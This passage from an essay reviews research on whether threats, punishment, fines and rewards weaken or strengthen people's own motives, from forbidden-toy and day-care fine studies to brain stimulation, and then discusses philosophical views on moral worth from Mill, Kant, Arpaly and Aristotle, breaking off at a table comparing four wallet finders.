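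Aronson and Carlsmith explained this by insufficient justification, drawing on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it unpleasant to have two conflicting thoughts. A child who likes a toy but isn't playing with it has such a conflict. If she expects the experimenter to leave angrily and never come back, she knows why she isn't playing with the toy. If she expects him only to be annoyed, that hardly seems a good enough reason, so she finds a better one by deciding that the toy isn't much fun. Parents might use the same principle by threatening a child just enough to stop him from hitting his sister, so that he has to find his own reason not to.

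A child who comes to like a forbidden toy less may still play with it, and the change in preference may not last. After 45 days, five of the 11 children given the mild threat first ranked the forbidden toy lower than they originally had, compared with two of the 11 given the severe threat first. This difference could be due to chance.

In *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965), Jonathan Freedman tested whether the severity of a threat affects later behaviour. He forbade primary-school boys to play with a battery-powered robot, using a mild or a severe threat, and left them alone with it. Nearly all obeyed. Several weeks later, another adult let the same boys play with any toys, including the robot. Roughly a third of those who had heard the mild threat played with it, compared with at least two-thirds of those who had heard the severe one. When Freedman had stayed in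 the room during the first session, the severity of the threat made no such difference later. This fits the idea of insufficient justification, because a boy who knows an adult is watching has an obvious reason to obey even when the threat is mild.

Mark Lepper extended the test to honesty in 1973. Three weeks after a similar session with a forbidden toy, a different experimenter gave seven- and eight-year-olds a game in which they could win a prize only by lying about their scores. Children who had obeyed the mild threat cheated less than those who had obeyed the severe one, and a group that had heard no prohibition fell in between.

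Lepper's result is hard to explain by dissonance alone, because deciding that a toy is boring gives a child no reason to be honest in a different game. He preferred self-perception theory, the idea that people work out what they are like partly from what they do. *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior*, a BCcampus psychology textbook chapter, describes the original experiment the same way. A boy who leaves the robot alone under a mild threat may conclude that he is the sort of boy who does as he is told, while a boy under a severe threat learns only that he was scared. Bénabou and Tirole give a similar explanation for good conduct in private. Self-perception could also explain why toddlers helped less after being rewarded for helping.

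Dissonance theory has also become less secure. A joint test by 39 laboratories, reported in 2024, had nearly 4,900 participants, many of whom wrote essays against their own opinions. The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their minds more, because they can't tell themselves they had no choice, but the test did not find this. It involved no threats or children, but the result is another reason to look for a different explanation.

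Other explanations are possible. A severe threat may make a child think so much about the angry adult that she forgets the rule, as Hoffman would expect, or it may make her resent adults in general. The experiments cannot show which explanation is right, and they were small by modern standards. They also depended on a mild threat being enough to make the children obey. Before the first experiment, the experimenter had spent several weeks playing with the children, so they may have cared a good deal about not annoying him. Kochanska's fearless children might have ignored a mild threat from a stranger and played with the toy, and then they would have had no obedience to explain to themselves.

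### Punishment and lying

A child who has learned only caution can also break a rule and deny it. In 2011 Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee compared 84 three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools. According to Carol Church, a writer at the University of Florida, the schools were similar in most ways except discipline. Teachers at one hit pupils with a stick, slapped them or pinched them, while teachers at the other used reprimands and time-outs.

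An experimenter played a guessing game with each child at two schools, one of which was punitive. She told the child not to look at a hidden toy, then left the room. Most of the children peeked. When she came back and asked, 94% of the peekers at the punitive school denied it, compared with 54% at the other school. Children at the punitive school were also better at keeping up the lie when asked further questions. Harsh discipline had evidently not taught most of them to resist temptation in private, but it may have taught them to hide what they had done.

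Talwar and Lee compared only two schools, so they could not rule out other differences between the two groups of children. Parents who choose a school that hits children may also hit them at home. In a later experiment, the researchers varied the threat of punishment themselves. *The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (2015) reports that 372 children aged four to eight faced the same temptation to peek. McGill's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn't work* (2014) gives the number who peeked as 251, and about two-thirds of them lied about it.

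In one experiment, the experimenter asked children whether they had peeked. Before asking, she sometimes said that telling the truth would make her happy, and sometimes that it would make the child happy with himself. Some children also expected punishment if they had peeked. The appeal to a child's own standards worked better when he did not expect punishment. Fear of punishment may therefore weaken an existing conscience, at least temporarily.

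This would not surprise a follower of Becker. A child who expects a slap for peeking has more to gain by lying about it. He may think that peeking is wrong and still lie to avoid the slap. The experiments show that harsh punishment makes confession less attractive, but not that it stops children from accepting the rule against peeking.

Two recent studies in Singapore looked for longer-term effects. One, by Ding Xiao Pan and Liwen Yu, followed 479 families (National University of Singapore [NUS], 2026). Children whose fathers were stricter and more controlling when the children were four and a half were more likely to cheat in a dart game at six. These children also tended to be more self-critical, and Ding and Yu think that some cheated because they could not bear to do badly. If so, those children had internalised their fathers' demand for success more thoroughly than the rule against cheating.

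In the other study, a team that included Ryan Hong followed 302 families while their children were aged seven to nine. Harsh punishment, such as slapping, at age seven predicted more lying and cheating at eight, which in turn predicted harsher punishment at nine. Both sides of the argument about cause may therefore be right. Parents may slap children for lying, and children may lie because they fear being slapped.

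### Spanking, difficult children and shared genes

In 2016 Elizabeth Gershoff and Andrew Grogan-Kaylor published a meta-analysis of 75 studies of spanking, covering 160,927 children. They excluded harsher violence, such as beating a child with an object. Of the 17 outcomes they examined, 13 were reliably associated with spanking, and on all 13 the children who had been spanked did worse. For example, they were more aggressive and had internalised moral rules less. The average difference was 0.33 standard deviations, or a correlation of about 0.16. Differences in spanking would therefore account for less than 3% of the variation in how children turned out.

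The correlation between spanking and later misbehaviour may exaggerate the effect of spanking, because difficult children provoke more of it. Christopher Ferguson's 2013 analysis pooled studies that had followed children over time and adjusted for their initial behaviour. The correlation between spanking and later aggression and rule-breaking was only about 0.07.

Such adjustments can also mislead. In 2010 Robert Larzelere and his colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to other ways of dealing with bad behaviour, including grounding and psychotherapy, and found that these also appeared to make children more antisocial. Therapy probably did not cause this. Parents tend to seek help when a child is getting worse, which a single earlier measurement of behaviour does not fully capture. Spanking could look harmful for the same reason.

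Parents and children also share genes, so an impulsive mother may slap more readily and have an impulsive son even if her slaps do him no lasting harm. If parents punish children partly for behaviour that genes influence, they should treat identical twins more alike than non-identical ones. Sara Jaffee and her colleagues tested this in a 2004 study of 1,116 pairs of five-year-old British twins. Genetic differences between children explained about a quarter of the variation in ordinary physical punishment but only about 7% in physical abuse. Children's behaviour therefore seems to affect how often their parents smack them, but it does much less to explain why some parents abuse their children.

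Identical twins also allow a more direct test. In 2021 Alexandra Burt and her colleagues found that when parents treated one identical twin more harshly than the other, that twin tended to be more aggressive and break more rules. The twins share their genes, family income and neighbourhood, so none of these can explain the difference. But one twin might have behaved worse for another reason, such as an illness or different friends, and been treated more harshly as a result.

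Researchers cannot randomly assign children to be spanked, but they can randomly offer training to parents. Programmes that teach parents to praise good behaviour, give clear instructions and replace smacking with calm, consistent time-outs usually reduce aggression and defiance. This is good evidence that parents can manage without violence, but not that they can manage without sanctions, because a time-out is also a sanction. Most of these trials also measure how children behave when their parents are watching, not what they do when they are alone.

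### Discipline in other cultures

How a child interprets being smacked may depend on how common smacking is. In 2005 Jennifer Lansford and her colleagues published a study of 336 mothers and their children in China, India, Italy, Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand. Children whose mothers used physical discipline more often were generally more aggressive and anxious. The link was weaker, but still present, in countries where such discipline was more common. The weaker link fits Grusec and Goodnow's argument that children are more likely to accept a rule if they think the discipline is fair. A boy whose friends' mothers all smack them may not take a smack as a sign that his own mother dislikes him.

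Some of Kochanska's findings also held among 95 Chinese mothers and toddlers. Children who cleared up more eagerly at 25 months were better at following their mothers' rules at five and had fewer behaviour problems. For these eager children, a mother's respect for their autonomy went with better internalisation, and negative control went with more behaviour problems. Among reluctant children, however, those with more controlling mothers followed an experimenter's rules better at five and had fewer behaviour problems, while those given more freedom had internalised their mothers' rules less well.

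Dividing 95 children in this way leaves small groups, so the result may not replicate. It also fits poorly with Kochanska's view that forceful discipline makes reluctant children more resentful. Perhaps a toddler who does not yet want to cooperate needs firm limits before explanations and choices can help him much.

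## Whether sanctions weaken or strengthen people's own motives

Adults usually have their own motives before anyone threatens them with a penalty. A driver who slows down near a school may already care about the children there. Economists long assumed that a speed camera would add the fear of a fine without changing this concern. The camera could instead weaken the concern (crowding out) or strengthen it (crowding in).

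A sanction can weaken people's own motives even while it improves their conduct. Suppose 40 out of 100 drivers on a road slow down out of concern for children. The council installs a camera and 80 slow down, but 15 of the original 40 now do so only to avoid a fine. The road is safer, and the loss of motive becomes visible only when the council removes the camera and just 25 drivers slow down. If 60 still slowed down, the camera would seem to have given some drivers a new motive or habit. People's behaviour after a sanction ends is therefore often better evidence of their motives than their behaviour under it.

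### How a fine could change a motive

A fine can lead people to treat a duty as something they can pay to avoid. A father who was ashamed to keep a teacher waiting may stop feeling ashamed once lateness costs him €3, because he now thinks he is buying her time. A sanction can also signal distrust. An employee who works hard partly because her manager trusts her has less reason to do so once he starts checking her hours. Finally, a sanction can give people another explanation for their own conduct. A man who has always recycled may decide, once the council fines people who don't, that he does it because of the fine. This is the overjustification effect again, with a penalty in place of a reward.

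Sanctions can also strengthen people's own motives. A heavy penalty for drink-driving may persuade people that it is worse than they had thought. Legal scholars call this the expressive function of law. When free riders are punished, people who are willing to contribute as long as others do can do so without being exploited. Sanctions can also create habits, so a driver who has slowed down at the same corner every day for a year to avoid a fine may keep doing so after enforcement ends.

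### The day-care fines

The best-known evidence of harm comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which closed at four in the afternoon. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children. For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini recorded late pick-ups for 20 weeks in 1998. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late. They abolished it at the start of the seventeenth week. The table gives averages calculated from the weekly records.

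| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, rest of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Becker's rule predicts less lateness when lateness costs more, but the parents came late more often once they were fined. Many readers have concluded that the fine destroyed their sense of duty. Babysitters in Israel then earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely arrived after half past four, so the fine was close to the going rate for the extra care.

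Gneezy and Rustichini were more cautious and offered another explanation, in which the parents are entirely selfish. The contract with the centre did not specify a penalty for coming late. Some parents may have been punctual because they feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. They learned from the fine that the worst they faced was 10 shekels. When the fine ended, they still knew that the owner was lenient, so they kept coming late.

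The explanation based on duty needs more assumptions. Parents must believe that they should use a favour sparingly but may buy as much of a service as they like, and they must treat a fine as a price. These assumptions still don't explain why parents kept arriving late after the fine ended and the teacher was once more doing them a favour. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest a further rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", but admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal. They could not rule out either explanation. The most famous example of crowding out may therefore have been weakened deterrence, in which a small, certain penalty replaced a vague and frightening one.

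*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks, this time recording each family's lateness separately. Lateness rose again in the six centres with the fine, and rose further once the fine ended. It increased most in families that had already been late most often. This counts slightly against the idea that the fine weakened parents' conscience, since the most punctual parents presumably had the most conscience to lose. However, some of them may have had no use for extra time.

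Both studies came from the same researchers and involved only a few centres. When other researchers asked online workers to imagine the day-care situation, the workers expected to be late less with a fine, and their answers returned to the starting point when the fine was removed. This suggests that the result depends on details of the Israeli centres, but it doesn't refute the field studies, because people are poor judges of what they would do at the end of a long working day.

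In a laboratory, researchers can separate the price explanation from the fear of something worse. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance to do a tedious task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants could break it for free, some had to pay the partner a small sum, and others had to pay in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups.

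That average combined two opposite reactions, since payments made selfish participants more likely to do the work and participants who generally cared about others less likely. In a fourth group, the payment went to the experimenter, so it could not compensate the partner, and caring participants became more likely to keep the agreement. This is the clearest support for the price explanation, because the fine seems to have discouraged people only when they could regard it as settling a debt. But the result depends on dividing participants by their attitudes, and patterns found this way often fail to replicate.

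### Control as a sign of distrust

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied a restriction instead of a fine. In their experiment, one player, the agent, had 120 points and decided how many to give to another, the principal, who started with none. Each point given was worth two to the principal. Before the agent chose, the principal could either set a minimum or let her give any amount. A selfish agent would give nothing if free and exactly the minimum if controlled, so the principal should always have ended up with more points by setting a minimum.

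When the principal could require a minimum of 10 points, agents gave 23.0 points on average if he left them free and 17.5 if he imposed the minimum. With a minimum of 20, the principal gained from imposing it, because selfish agents then had to give enough to make up for what the others withheld. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. When the experimenters imposed the same minimum, agents gave considerably more than when a principal had chosen it. The agents seem to have minded what the principal's choice implied about them more than the loss of freedom.

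The size of the effect is doubtful. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the experiment three times with 364 students, using low and medium minimums. They found hidden costs, but mostly small ones, and their results largely conflicted with the original. In another variation, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum bound both players, which makes sense if people object to being singled out. A manager who clocks in alongside her staff may cause less resentment than one who requires only her staff to clock in.

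### Rewards for drawing

Psychologists had been studying a similar problem with rewards since the early 1970s. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) chose 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of them a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the children could choose to play with the pens or with other things. Those who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had received the surprise. This fits well with overjustification, the idea that people rewarded for something they enjoy come to see the reward as their reason for doing it, because the children who received the surprise could not have been drawing to get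 a certificate.

In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 such experiments. Expected, tangible rewards reduced how much people later chose to do the activity by roughly a third of a standard deviation, while praise increased it by about the same amount. Judy Cameron and David Pierce, the main critics, had concluded from an earlier meta-analysis that rewards did little harm in general. In 2001, they and Katherine Banko found that promised, tangible rewards did harm when people received them for an interesting task regardless of how well they did it, but that rewards could increase interest in dull tasks. The two sides disagreed mainly about how often the harmful conditions occur outside a laboratory.

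These experiments measured how much people enjoy an activity, but people rarely file a tax return or keep an awkward promise because they enjoy it. If these acts are like dull tasks, a sanction might do little damage to people's motives for doing them. The toddlers who helped less after receiving cubes are a closer comparison to moral behaviour, though they too may have enjoyed helping.

### What a sanction teaches people about others

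Many people cooperate only if they expect others to, so a sanction can weaken their willingness without changing what they value. If a camera is pointed at an office coffee tin and everyone pays, nobody learns who would have paid without it. When the camera breaks, each person has to guess how many others will still pay, and those who guess too low may stop paying.

*Undermining trust and cooperation* (Mulder et al., 2006) reports three experiments in which participants chose between their own interest and their group's. Some first faced a penalty for selfish choices, which the researchers then removed. These participants had less trust that others were internally motivated to cooperate than participants who had never faced a penalty. Among people who had started out trusting, those who had faced the penalty also cooperated less. In similar experiments by other researchers, cooperation fell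 when rewards and punishments ended, and a moral appeal worked as well as sanctions and had a longer-lasting effect.

Such a sanction can create the need for itself. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, found that people who already had a sanctioning system strongly supported it whatever they learned about how the group was doing, and that having one made them more pessimistic about what the group could achieve. Because the sanction partly caused this pessimism, their wish to keep it is poor evidence that they would have needed it if nobody had introduced it.

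Inspections may also affect honesty in situations they don't cover. In *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty*, Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval (2021) observed 708 bus and tram passengers in Lyon, France. An assistant noted who validated a ticket on boarding. When a passenger got off, an actor walking behind pretended to find a €5 note on the pavement and asked whether the passenger had dropped it. On some journeys, the transport company's inspectors had just checked all the tickets.

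Among passengers who had validated a ticket, 32% took the money when there had been no inspection and 51% took it after one. Among those who had not validated a ticket, the figures were 53% and 67%. Fare dodgers might have wanted to recover their fine, but that wouldn't explain the increase among the honest passengers, who had paid none. The effect was larger when more inspectors had boarded, especially among the honest passengers. Galeotti and colleagues therefore suggest that a large team makes people think cheating is common, which makes them less honest themselves.

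The researchers could not choose which passengers met an inspector, and the company inspected some areas and times more than others. The difference was still about 15 percentage points after adjusting for time, area, line and the passenger's appearance. Passengers might also have been irritable after a ticket check. The actor approached them within minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone was less honest the next day.

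### Cooperation that carries over

Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand (2016) found that good behaviour can carry over too. Their participants played a series of prisoner's dilemmas, in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. For some participants, each game had a seven in eight chance of continuing for another round with the same partner, so anyone who defected could expect retaliation. For others, the chance was one in eight, and defection usually went unanswered. Everyone then played games with strangers they would never meet again.

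Participants from the long games were more generous to these strangers, trusted people more and were more willing to pay to punish selfishness. The difference appeared mainly among those who relied on intuition, as measured by a short test of trick questions. This looks like habit, which fits the enforcement view that private honesty is a rule of thumb.

The discipline in these games came from partners. In 2017 Michael Stagnaro, Antonio Arechar and Rand instead used a central institution that fined people who contributed too little to a group project. People who had played under a strong version of it later gave more to a stranger in a dictator game than those who had played under a weak one, but they were no more willing to punish selfishness themselves. Both experiments lasted only about as long as a laboratory session, so any habits they formed may have been short-lived.

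Sanctions made people more generous in the laboratory but less honest in Lyon, possibly because of what they saw. In the laboratory, sanctions surrounded participants with people who were cooperating, while passengers on the Lyon tram saw a team looking for cheats. If this explanation is right, the same fine could strengthen or weaken a norm, depending on whether it makes compliance or violation more visible. Nobody has directly compared the two in one setting.

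### Obeying an authority that deserves it

The American psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey willingly when they think an authority is legitimate, meaning entitled to their obedience. In 1984 his team interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. The interviewers asked people how often they broke six laws, including those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, how likely they thought they were to be caught, and what they thought of the police and courts. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler reported that people who regarded the authorities as legitimate said they broke the law less. Legitimacy mattered more than the perceived risk of being caught, and people's belief that the act was wrong mattered most.

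Tyler also found that people's views of the authorities depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had won or lost. A driver may accept a fine from an officer who listens, explains and applies the same rule to everybody. On this account, a sanction need not weaken people's willingness to obey, and a fair one may support it.

All of Tyler's measures of obedience were people's own reports, and people who say they respect the police may also be more likely to say they never drop litter, whether or not it is true. Raymond Paternoster and his colleagues had a better measure in 1997, when they reanalysed records from an experiment on domestic violence in Milwaukee. Arrested men who felt that the police had treated them fairly were less likely to assault a partner again. But police officers may be more courteous to calmer men, who are also less likely to reoffend.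 Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the field in 2017 and concluded that researchers had established the correlations but had not shown that fair treatment makes people obey the law.

Accepting a rule as legitimate also differs from agreeing with it. A woman who pays a tax because parliament passed it no longer needs the threat of an audit, but she might stop paying if parliament repealed the tax or if she lost faith in parliament. Kelman might call her motive internalised if she values the rule of law, but she has internalised a duty to obey, which can lead her to follow bad laws as readily as good ones.

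### When each effect occurs

The economists Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments in 2012 and found that incentives often crowded out people's own motives and somewhat less often strengthened them. They proposed that an incentive can give people information about whoever imposes it, suggest what kind of situation they are in, threaten their sense of autonomy, or change how they form new preferences. The first three explanations fit reasonably well, in that order, with the principal's distrust, the day-care fine and the rewarded drawings.

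They contrasted the Israeli fine with a small levy on plastic shopping bags that Ireland introduced in 2002. Bag use fell by more than 90% within weeks. A publicity campaign had explained the purpose of the levy, and carrying a plastic bag became embarrassing. The day-care centres had announced their fine on a notice board, explaining only that some parents had been coming late. The comparison is suggestive, but it was easier for shoppers to bring a bag than for parents stuck at work to arrive on time.

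Experiments support the idea that the explanation given for a sanction affects how people respond to it. Kurz, Thomas and Fonseca (2014) told students that they would lose their £2 fee if they arrived more than 15 minutes late for an experiment. 80% arrived on time when the notice presented this as a penalty for causing inconvenience, compared with 60% when it presented the same £2 as compensation for the cost of delays. In a second study, people regarded lateness as more of a moral offence if the fine was presented as a punishment.

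A harsher penalty can also make an act seem worse, but only if people trust whoever imposes it. In a 2009 study by Laetitia Mulder and her colleagues, some students read that their university mildly rebuked people who cheated in exams, while others read that it expelled them from the exam. The severe penalty made students disapprove more of cheating only if they trusted the university.

*Fee vs Fine* describes an experiment that fits this pattern badly. Participants could take money, but some had to pay a fee before taking it, and others had to pay a fine of the same value afterwards. The fee reduced the total taken, while the fine had no clear overall effect. If calling something a price destroys people's scruples, the fee should have done more harm than the fine. Both penalties led some people to take more and others to stop taking anything. Having to pay first may have made people think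 harder about whether to take the money at all.

The effect of a sanction also depends on who chooses it. In 2010 Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman let groups vote on whether to fine people who failed to cooperate, and sometimes had a computer override the vote at random. The fine increased cooperation more when the group chose it than when the computer imposed it, even among people who had voted the same way. When a group votes for a fine, its members learn that others want to cooperate, which may remove the doubt that Mulder and her colleagues' sanction created.

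Trust seems to help even where nobody votes. Balliet and Van Lange pooled 83 studies of public goods games from 18 societies, with 7,361 participants, and found that punishment increased cooperation more in societies where people generally trust one another. This is consistent with the failure of punishment in cities such as Athens. It is also compatible with the finding that trusting people cooperated less after a penalty was withdrawn, because that finding concerns behaviour after a sanction ends rather than while it is in force.

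The two Bavarian church trials suggested that the strength of the original motive also matters. Someone who is sure why she pays has little reason to look for another explanation for paying when she receives a warning letter.

### Stimulating the brain

If conduct under threat and voluntary conduct depend on partly different processes, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other in the same way. Ruff, Ugazio and Fehr (2013), in *Changing social norm compliance with noninvasive brain stimulation*, tried to do this by passing a weak electric current through the scalp, which makes the brain tissue underneath more or less excitable depending on the current's direction. They targeted the right lateral prefrontal cortex, an area behind the right side of the forehead that is active when people follow a norm to avoid punishment.

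The 63 participants were all women. Live Science's *Zapping the Brain Makes People Obey Social Norms* describes them as Swiss students. Each received money and decided how much to share with an anonymous partner. In some rounds, the partner could punish her for giving too little. According to Scientific American's *Brain Stimulation Can Control Compliance with Social Norms*, participants gave 10–25% of the money when the partner could not punish them and 40–50% when the partner could.

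Sharing under the threat of punishment rose by 33.5% when the researchers made the area more excitable and fell by 22.7% when they made it less excitable. Voluntary sharing moved in the opposite direction each time. Participants' beliefs about what was fair and how severely they would be punished stayed the same, so the current seems to have changed how they used those beliefs.

This result is evidence against the simplest form of the enforcement view, that people who share voluntarily are just responding to a weaker threat. If so, anything that increased sharing under a strong threat should also have increased it at least a little with no threat. The result is also evidence against a single "norm-following" process that works the same way with or without sanctions.

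Stimulating the same brain area changed both voluntary sharing and sharing under threat of punishment, so the results don't imply that the brain has separate systems for fear and conscience. Ruff told Scientific American that stimulation does not make participants "better people" but makes them more sensitive to whether punishment is possible. Someone who gives more when threatened and less when safe is complying strategically, so the area may simply help people adjust their conduct to the circumstances. The experiment cannot show whether an internalised norm, sympathy or habit drives voluntary sharing when this adjustment is weaker.

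Two later experiments without sanctions give conflicting results about the same area.

| Experiment | What participants could do | Area more excitable | Area less excitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruff and colleagues | Share money with a powerless partner | Shared less | Shared more |
| Gross and colleagues | Obey an arbitrary rule at a cost to themselves or someone else | Obeyed 32% of the time | Obeyed 52% of the time |
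| Li and colleagues | Contribute to a group project, with 35 units to spend | Gave 27.0 | Gave 10.7 |

Gross, Emmerling and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulation of Pro-Sociality and Rule-Following with Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, told 103 people always to put a ball in a box of a certain colour, whatever it cost. Participants whose brains the researchers had made less excitable obeyed costly rules more often, even when obedience took money from another person. The reported percentages leave out the 36 participants who obeyed every time. Gross and colleagues conclude that the stimulated area helps people weigh a rule against their own goals. This agrees with Ruff's comment. It also agrees with his results for voluntary sharing, if giving to a powerless partner means following a rule at one's own expense.

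Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Altered Voluntary Cooperative Norms Compliance*, found the opposite of Ruff's result for voluntary sharing in a study of 83 Chinese students. Those whose current was switched off after 30 seconds gave 17.2 of their 35 units. Those given a current that made the area more excitable gave more, and those given the reverse current gave less. Students with a more excitable area also named a higher sum as the "right" contribution, whereas Ruff's participants had not changed their view of what was fair. Li and colleagues still describe their findings as consistent with Ruff's, since stimulation changed compliance in both experiments.

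The two experiments used different games. Li's team also stimulated people before the game, with half the current that Gross's team applied during it, and placed the second electrode elsewhere. Both teams used a forehead electrode measuring five by seven centimetres, so the current must have reached neighbouring areas too. Pooled results from many experiments suggest that making the targeted area more excitable increases prosocial behaviour by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but this average could hide opposite effects on voluntary behaviour and behaviour under threat of punishment.

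None of these experiments tested crowding out. Ruff and his colleagues compared sharing with and without a threat, but they did not test whether the threat changed what participants would later do without it. Testing that would require following the same people after the punishment ended, as Mulder and her colleagues did, and for much longer than an afternoon.

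## Whether moral credit requires an internal motive

A driver who slows down near a school only because of a speed camera protects the children just as well as one who slows down because he cares about them. Most people would still think better of the driver who cares. Philosophers call the credit a person deserves for a right act the act's moral worth, and they disagree about which motives earn it.

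John Stuart Mill, the English utilitarian, distinguished moral credit from the rightness of the act. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he says that a man who saves someone from drowning does right whether he acts from duty or hopes for payment. But as the philosopher Nomy Arpaly points out in *Moral Worth* (2002), Mill also thought that motives matter a great deal when we judge the agent, because a motive can reveal a habit of mind that is likely to lead to useful or harmful acts later. A utilitarian can therefore approve of enforcement, such as a speed camera, and still think less of drivers who need it to make them slow down.

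### Kant's shopkeeper

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same price. In a busy town this is good business, so his customers get honest service but have no reason to think he acts from duty. Kant argues that if the shopkeeper does it for profit, his honesty has no moral worth.

Kant also denies moral worth to the actions of people who help others, with no selfish aim, because they delight in making them happy. He thinks their kindness deserves praise and encouragement but not esteem. He then imagines that grief deadens one such man's sympathy. If the man still helps others because it is his duty, Kant thinks his action has moral worth for the first time.

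Kant gives moral credit only to acts done from duty, because other motives produce right acts only by luck. Someone who keeps promises because people who break them tend to get caught will sometimes do better by breaking one, as Hobbes's Foole noticed. Sympathy can also mislead. In the philosopher Barbara Herman's example, a kind person sees someone struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum and wants to help, though the person may be stealing art. Sympathy led Batson's participants to move Sheri ahead of children who needed treatment more.

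For Kant, the right motive is respect for the moral law. Respect resembles fear because the law binds us whether we like it or not, but differs because we impose the law on ourselves. Kant tests a principle by asking whether we could want everyone to act on it. Many people who have internalised a norm would fall short of Kant's standard, since they have never asked whether the norm is right.

Simmons (1989), in *Kant on Moral Worth*, quotes a joke by Friedrich Schiller in which a man who enjoys helping his friends worries that he is not virtuous. He is told to despise them and then do his duty with aversion. A milder reading of Kant is that he removed sympathy from his examples only to make the motive of duty easier to see. Kant does say that motives are hardest to judge when people already want to do what duty requires. Even on this reading, someone who helps from sympathy alone earns no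 moral credit, which many people find hard to accept.

### Acting for the reasons that make an act right

Arpaly agrees with Kant that the shopkeeper earns no moral credit, but for a different reason. Suppose markets worked so well that the desire for profit always led to fair prices. The shopkeeper's motive would then be perfectly reliable, but his fairness would still be a kind of accident, as when someone reads *Lolita* for the scandal and happens to read a great novel. The same reasoning applies to enforcement. If cameras caught every thief in a city, fear could make everyone there behave honestly, but they would earn no moral credit for it.

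Arpaly holds that a right act has moral worth if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right, even if he doesn't believe it is right. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, although he believes this is stealing from Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and concludes that he is a bad boy. On Arpaly's account, he deserves praise despite this conclusion if he can't turn Jim in because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself, but not if he is merely squeamish.

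Huck has internalised a norm of his society and feels guilty about breaking it, but he acts well only because he fails to follow it. People can internalise bad norms, so an internal motive is not enough for moral credit.

Even a sincere wish to do right may not be enough for moral credit. Arpaly imagines an extremist called Ron who thinks that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. He would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. Arpaly gives him no credit for this, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

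Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, defends a view closer to Kant's. She holds that an act has moral worth only if it comes from both a concern for doing right and the knowledge that the act is right. On this view, Ron's act lacks moral worth because he knows too little about why killing is wrong. Huck's case is harder for her view to explain, unless he knows that his act is right but cannot admit it.

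Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, accepts Arpaly's view and argues that it creates a problem for utilitarians. If returning a wallet is right because it produces the most happiness overall, a woman who returns one thinking only of the owner is not acting for the reason that makes it right, yet she seems to deserve credit. A utilitarian could avoid this problem by following Mill and judging her by the kind of conduct her motive usually produces.

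Arpaly adds that credit depends on how deeply a person cares. One woman gives to charity even when she is severely depressed, another gives only when nothing is troubling her, and a third gives when a charity happens to ring while her credit card is within reach. All three may act for the right reasons, but the first cares most and deserves the most praise. On this view, Kant's grieving man seems so admirable because his concern for others is strong enough to survive his grief.

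### Virtue and self-control

Kant praises a man who is cold by temperament and helps purely from duty. Aristotle would have rated him lower. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that someone acts virtuously only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a firm and settled character. A virtuous person also wants to act well. Someone who has to master contrary desires shows self-control, which Aristotle thought good but not as good as virtue.

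Suppose one woman hands in a wallet after spending half an hour tempted to keep the cash, while another is never tempted. Aristotle would prefer the untempted woman, but it seems unfair to think less of the other if she has hungry children at home. The British philosopher Philippa Foot suggested looking at why returning the money is hard. If the woman is poor, returning it shows how honest she is, but if she is greedy, the struggle reveals a flaw in her honesty.

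Arpaly thinks settled habits matter only as evidence of what someone cares about. Her example is Steve, a teacher who has not missed a class in 26 years. He deserves credit for this if he is devoted to his students, but little if he follows a work ethic so blindly that he would be just as conscientious if he managed an unsafe fireworks factory that employed children. The people who waited at Gächter and colleagues' pointless traffic light may also have been following a rule blindly.

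### Four people return a wallet

Suppose four people each find a wallet containing €100 and hand it in untouched. Anna does so because she has noticed a camera, Ben because he wants his colleagues to admire him, Clara because she would feel guilty if she kept the money, and Dan because he cares about the owner. The table applies each view to these four cases.

| View | Anna (camera) | Ben (admiration) | Clara (guilt) | Dan (the owner) |
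|---|---|---|---|---|
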